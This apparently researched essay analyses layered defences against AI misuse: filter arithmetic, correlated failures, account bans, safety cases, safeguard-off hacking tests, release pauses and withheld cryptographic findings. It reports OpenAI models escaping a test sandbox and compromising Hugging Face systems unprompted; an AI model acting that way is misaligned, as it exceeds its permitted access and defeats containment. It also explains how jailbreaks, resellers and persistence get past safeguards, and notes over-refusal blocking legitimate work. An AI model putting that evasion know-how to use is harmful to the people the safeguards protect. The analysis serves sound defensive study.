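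Vaccines can shorten a pandemic, but they come later still, too late for people who die in the first months. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. That was very fast for a vaccine, yet by then official counts had reached about 1.5 million deaths.

Patches are the software equivalent of vaccines, and they are arriving in large numbers. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and attackers can study it to learn what it repairs.

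### A calculation with two layers

Suppose people make 10,000 harmful requests to an image service, each of which would do the same harm if it succeeded. The service blocks 95 percent, so 500 pictures get out. If removal averts 20 percent of the harm from those, the damage left over equals that of 400 pictures that nobody removed. In general, with N requests, a blocking rate b and a share r of the harm averted afterwards, the remaining harm is

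N × (1 − b) × (1 − r)

| | Removal averts nothing | Removal averts 20% | Removal averts 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking stops 95% | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Blocking stops 99% | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Raising blocking from 95 to 99 percent leaves 80, while raising removal from 20 to 80 percent leaves 100. Adding four percentage points of blocking therefore reduces harm slightly more than adding sixty points of removal, because the first change cuts the number of pictures that get out to a fifth, while the second cuts the remaining harm only to a quarter. However, gaining the last few points of blocking may make the model refuse too many legitimate requests.

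If the harm is complete at first release, only the left-hand column applies, because removal does not reduce the harm. This is true of a weapon recipe that somebody has already understood, and of the wrong that, according to Benn, a person commits simply by making an intimate deepfake.

The calculation also assumes that blocked users give up. Suppose instead that 30 percent of them get the same picture from another tool. With 95 percent blocking, 9,500 people are blocked and 2,850 of them succeed elsewhere. Adding the 500 that got through gives 3,350 pictures, and removal at 20 percent leaves the equivalent of 2,680. Raising blocking to 99 percent only lowers this to 2,456. Raising removal to 80 percent instead lowers it to 670, if removal works equally well on pictures from every tool.

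Whether a better filter or better removal ranks higher depends on the share of blocked users who succeed with another tool. Nobody has measured that share well for intimate deepfakes. A company that knows its users mostly arrive out of curiosity has good reason to spend on its filter, while a legislator, who has to consider all the tools at once, has more reason to spend on removal.

### When filters fail on the same requests

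Developers often describe their safeguards as layers, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 5 percent of harmful requests and their failures are independent, together they will miss 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 of every 10,000 harmful requests. If both filters fail on exactly the same requests, the second adds nothing and 500 get through.

Real filters presumably fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, both miss

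p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two defences each miss 5 percent of requests and their misses have a modest correlation of 0.3, together they miss about 1.7 percent, or 168 requests in 10,000. That is nearly seven times as many as they would miss if their misses were independent.

Some correlation between the defences' failures is likely. A model's refusals and a request classifier both respond to wording, so a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other, particularly if the company trained both on similar examples. A universal jailbreak is the extreme case, because one technique works on thousands of requests, each of which would otherwise be a separate chance to catch the attacker. Attackers also adapt, and those who get past the first filter are likely to be more skilled than the average person who tries, so the second filter faces harder requests than the ones in its own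 test.

Multiplying two separately measured miss rates therefore underestimates how often both layers fail. A better test counts how many of the requests that get past the first filter also get past the second. Failures should be closer to independent when the layers use different information. For example, a DNA synthesis company sees a sequence and a delivery address, which clever phrasing in a chatbot prompt cannot hide. This is a reason to fund barriers outside the AI service even when another filter inside it would be cheaper.

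### Accounts and identities

A filter that checks each request separately lets a persistent user keep trying. If it blocks 95 percent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92 percent chance of at least one success. If the service also monitors accounts and bans the user at the third blocked request, the chance of a success before the ban is about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³).

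That is still uncomfortably high for an intimate deepfake, which takes only one success. But someone who needs five answers for a weapon project has about a six-in-a-million chance of getting them before the third block, or somewhat more if the same jailbreak keeps working.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. The company also uses more context when monitoring those accounts, which should make it harder for users to split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's refusals are only the first layer of defence, so the remaining 8.5 percent isn't the failure rate of the whole service.

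Banning an account does little to stop someone who can open a new one in a minute. Verified access is meant to solve this by tying accounts to real people or organisations, and it also lets a developer give trusted users more access than the public. OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give security professionals wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

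Criminals already exploit a weakness in identity checks. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It attributed the rise largely to hacking software combined with either cheap open models or access to hosted models sold by illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A reseller can pass the identity check and then sell access to people who couldn't. The developer sees one busy customer, so it has to look at what an account does as well as who opened it.

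The checks also affect honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks unrelated to security. Wrongly stopping a security engineer could block a patch that might have protected thousands of people from an attacker using another tool. Over-refusal can therefore weaken the layer of defence that is supposed to catch what the filter misses.

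### Making a case that the safeguards are enough

A developer with five imperfect layers of defence still has to decide whether they make a model safe enough to release. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how it might decide. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear power stations.

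Clymer and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that could help a novice, defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The imagined developer uses refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks, bans and reports to the police. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them. Every 24 hours it retrains the model and classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

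The developer then hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards, and records how long each member needs to get answers to a representative set of harmful questions. Constant bans would interrupt this work, so the red team keeps its accounts, and the developer adds the time each ban would have taken up. A separate team measures how long it takes to open a new account despite the identity checks.

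These times go into what the researchers call an uplift model. It estimates the yearly harm as

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

where the chance of success depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. The uplift is the harm with the assistant minus the harm without it. Safeguards enter the model as lost time. If someone needs r answers, would normally get Q of them a day, and loses E(r) days to evading the safeguards, then after r/Q + E(r) days they are only as likely to succeed as an unhindered user is after r/Q days.

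A filter that can be beaten is still useful if beating it takes longer than most attackers will tolerate. In an invented example, a project needs 60 answers, and a novice facing no safeguards gets three a day and finishes in 20 days. If safeguards add three days to each answer, the project takes 200 days. If 40 percent of novices would persist for 20 days but only 2 percent for 200, the safeguards stop 95 percent of those who would otherwise have got all 60 answers, even though every answer can still be obtained eventually.

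Safeguards can also fail suddenly after release, when somebody shares a universal jailbreak. In the researchers' simulation of this, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because novices still need time to finish their projects. The researchers assume that the developer can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time. Both figures are illustrative, and the researchers call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The model is mainly useful for making a developer write down how fast it must react, which isn't clear from a test score alone.

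Clymer and colleagues say such a case is hard to justify when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave open the problem of harms that happen faster than a developer can respond. Intimate deepfakes present both difficulties. At the rate Grok reached, it would have produced about 270,000 sexualised images during a repair that took 24 hours. For biological weapons, months of laboratory work may give the developer time to act, unless one answer supplies the only step that an otherwise capable person was missing. The case does not cover that person, because it is limited to novices.

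Developers have adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme to investigate new jailbreaks, and retests Astra against those it found earlier so that updates don't reintroduce old vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which concerns risks during training, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that their arguments can't yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

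### Hacking ability with the safeguards switched off

A developer can also argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case and contrasts it with one that relies on safeguards. The inability argument has become very difficult to make for hacking.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike in earlier tests, the designers left no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the test measured the hacking ability that the safeguards have to block, not how well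 they block it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. That cost alone will not put off many criminals. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and a technical fault ended the twelfth. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute had spent five months building the test, and that a British minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027.

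The simulated network had no security staff, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to it than the institute intended. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could stay hidden in a real company or do lasting damage there. The NCSC warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could get into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards.

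Two other assessments of GPT-6 Astra seem to conflict. OpenAI's experts found that it could discover new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evaluators probably used different targets and definitions of "hardened". Both findings make the safeguards on these models very important.

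Those safeguards won't protect anyone for long on their own. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, since they trail the best models by about four to six months. Blocking at hosted services mainly gives defenders time to fix weak points, so its value depends on how quickly they do so. If organisations fixed 15 percent of their remaining weak points each month, 38 percent would still be open after six months, compared with fewer than 2 percent if they fixed half each month.

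OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window" and recommends that governments and companies give defenders advanced AI before attackers catch up. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the tools, but the timing argument still holds. The harder problem is that defenders move slowly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior NCSC official argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent's experiment on somebody else's network fails, but a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its own systems could lose the use of them.

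The NCSC now advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and to disconnect whatever they can't patch. The recent rise in attacks suggests this could achieve a lot, because the agency says the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. An ordinary patch or a changed password might have stopped an attacker who used an open model, whereas a stricter filter at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have.

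### Delaying a release

A developer can also hold back the whole model until its other defences are ready. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

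The six-week delay in that headline is a separate measure that applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building Anthropic's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The models that customers already use stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from model development to safety and security work.

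The earlier argument about the value of waiting applies unusually well to this kind of release pause, because the company can improve and test its classifiers without releasing the model. The pause ends when the classifiers are good enough, although Anthropic itself judges when they are. OpenAI similarly delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

Competition limits what one company's pause can achieve. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker filters during the pause, would-be attackers can use that model instead, and the pause delays the harm by a few weeks at most. The pause still helps if rivals also pause, as Amodei hopes they will, or if the extra weeks are used for patching.

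A pause on public release also doesn't cover what a model does inside the company. During internal hacking tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face without being instructed to. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. A model that can act as well as write can release harmful output before the product exists. For this reason, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists containment during research first, then testing and monitoring when staff use a model, and then protection against misuse by the public.

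### Not publishing a method

Sometimes the developer is the first to have dangerous knowledge. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), the companies told the American government promptly, restricted access to the findings, and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models so that users can't get help with new attacks of this kind.

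Withholding the method is the simplest way to prevent harm before first release. Nobody has to guess a stranger's intentions or refuse a request. It suits this case because a remedy exists but takes time. Newer encryption standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, but organisations have to replace the old systems one by one. The two companies have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

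Part of the damage from broken encryption would also be irreversible. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages can keep them until they find a way to read them, and new encryption can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The companies haven't said whether the weaknesses would make recorded messages readable, and they see no immediate threat to the public. If the weaknesses would, each month the method stays secret gives organisations more time to change systems before their traffic becomes readable.

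One drawback of secrecy is that outside cryptographers can't check the findings or judge how urgent the change is, so everyone else has to take the word of two companies and a government. Secrecy also can't last indefinitely. The weaknesses have always been there, and other laboratories may look harder now that they know there is something to find. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her point supports doing the research and moving to the new standards quickly, which doesn't require publishing a working method before the change is complete.

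### Whether the defences belong in the model

In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the industry expects too much of the model, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model lacks. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email persuades somebody to open a dangerous link or attachment. The email's text may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger is in the attachment, which an email provider can scan but the model that wrote the text has no access to. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for anything bad, and conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model.

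This seems right for phishing. A filter strict enough to stop fraudulent emails would have to refuse a large share of office correspondence, and downstream defences already exist and also work against human fraudsters. It is also right for much of the code attackers use, since administrators need the same scripts to test their own networks.

Amodei (2026), by contrast, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. His position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it sounds. Bans, identity checks and separate classifiers are all outside the model, even though the same company runs them, and are meant to supply context that the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against relying on refusals alone, but much weaker against a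 hosted service that monitors its accounts.

The strongest argument against relying on downstream defences concerns harms that they can't adequately address. An intimate deepfake, for example, is harmful in itself. The service may not know whether the person depicted consented, but no later party is better placed to find out before the first copy exists, and for CSAM consent is irrelevant.

Blocking the most dangerous answers about biological weapons is worthwhile, as long as it doesn't lead people to neglect DNA screening. Most questions about viruses are innocent, and screening is a real defence after a model has answered. But screening has gaps, and a vaccine would come too late for many people.

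The right combination of defences against hacking is changing as models move from writing code to carrying out attacks. When a model writes a single script, there is almost no evidence of how somebody will use it. But a hosted agent that spends five hours breaking into a network produces a record of every step. The company running it may have more context than the victim does, and it can stop the attack halfway, which an email scanner could not do. The company loses that advantage when the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, and defence then depends on patches.
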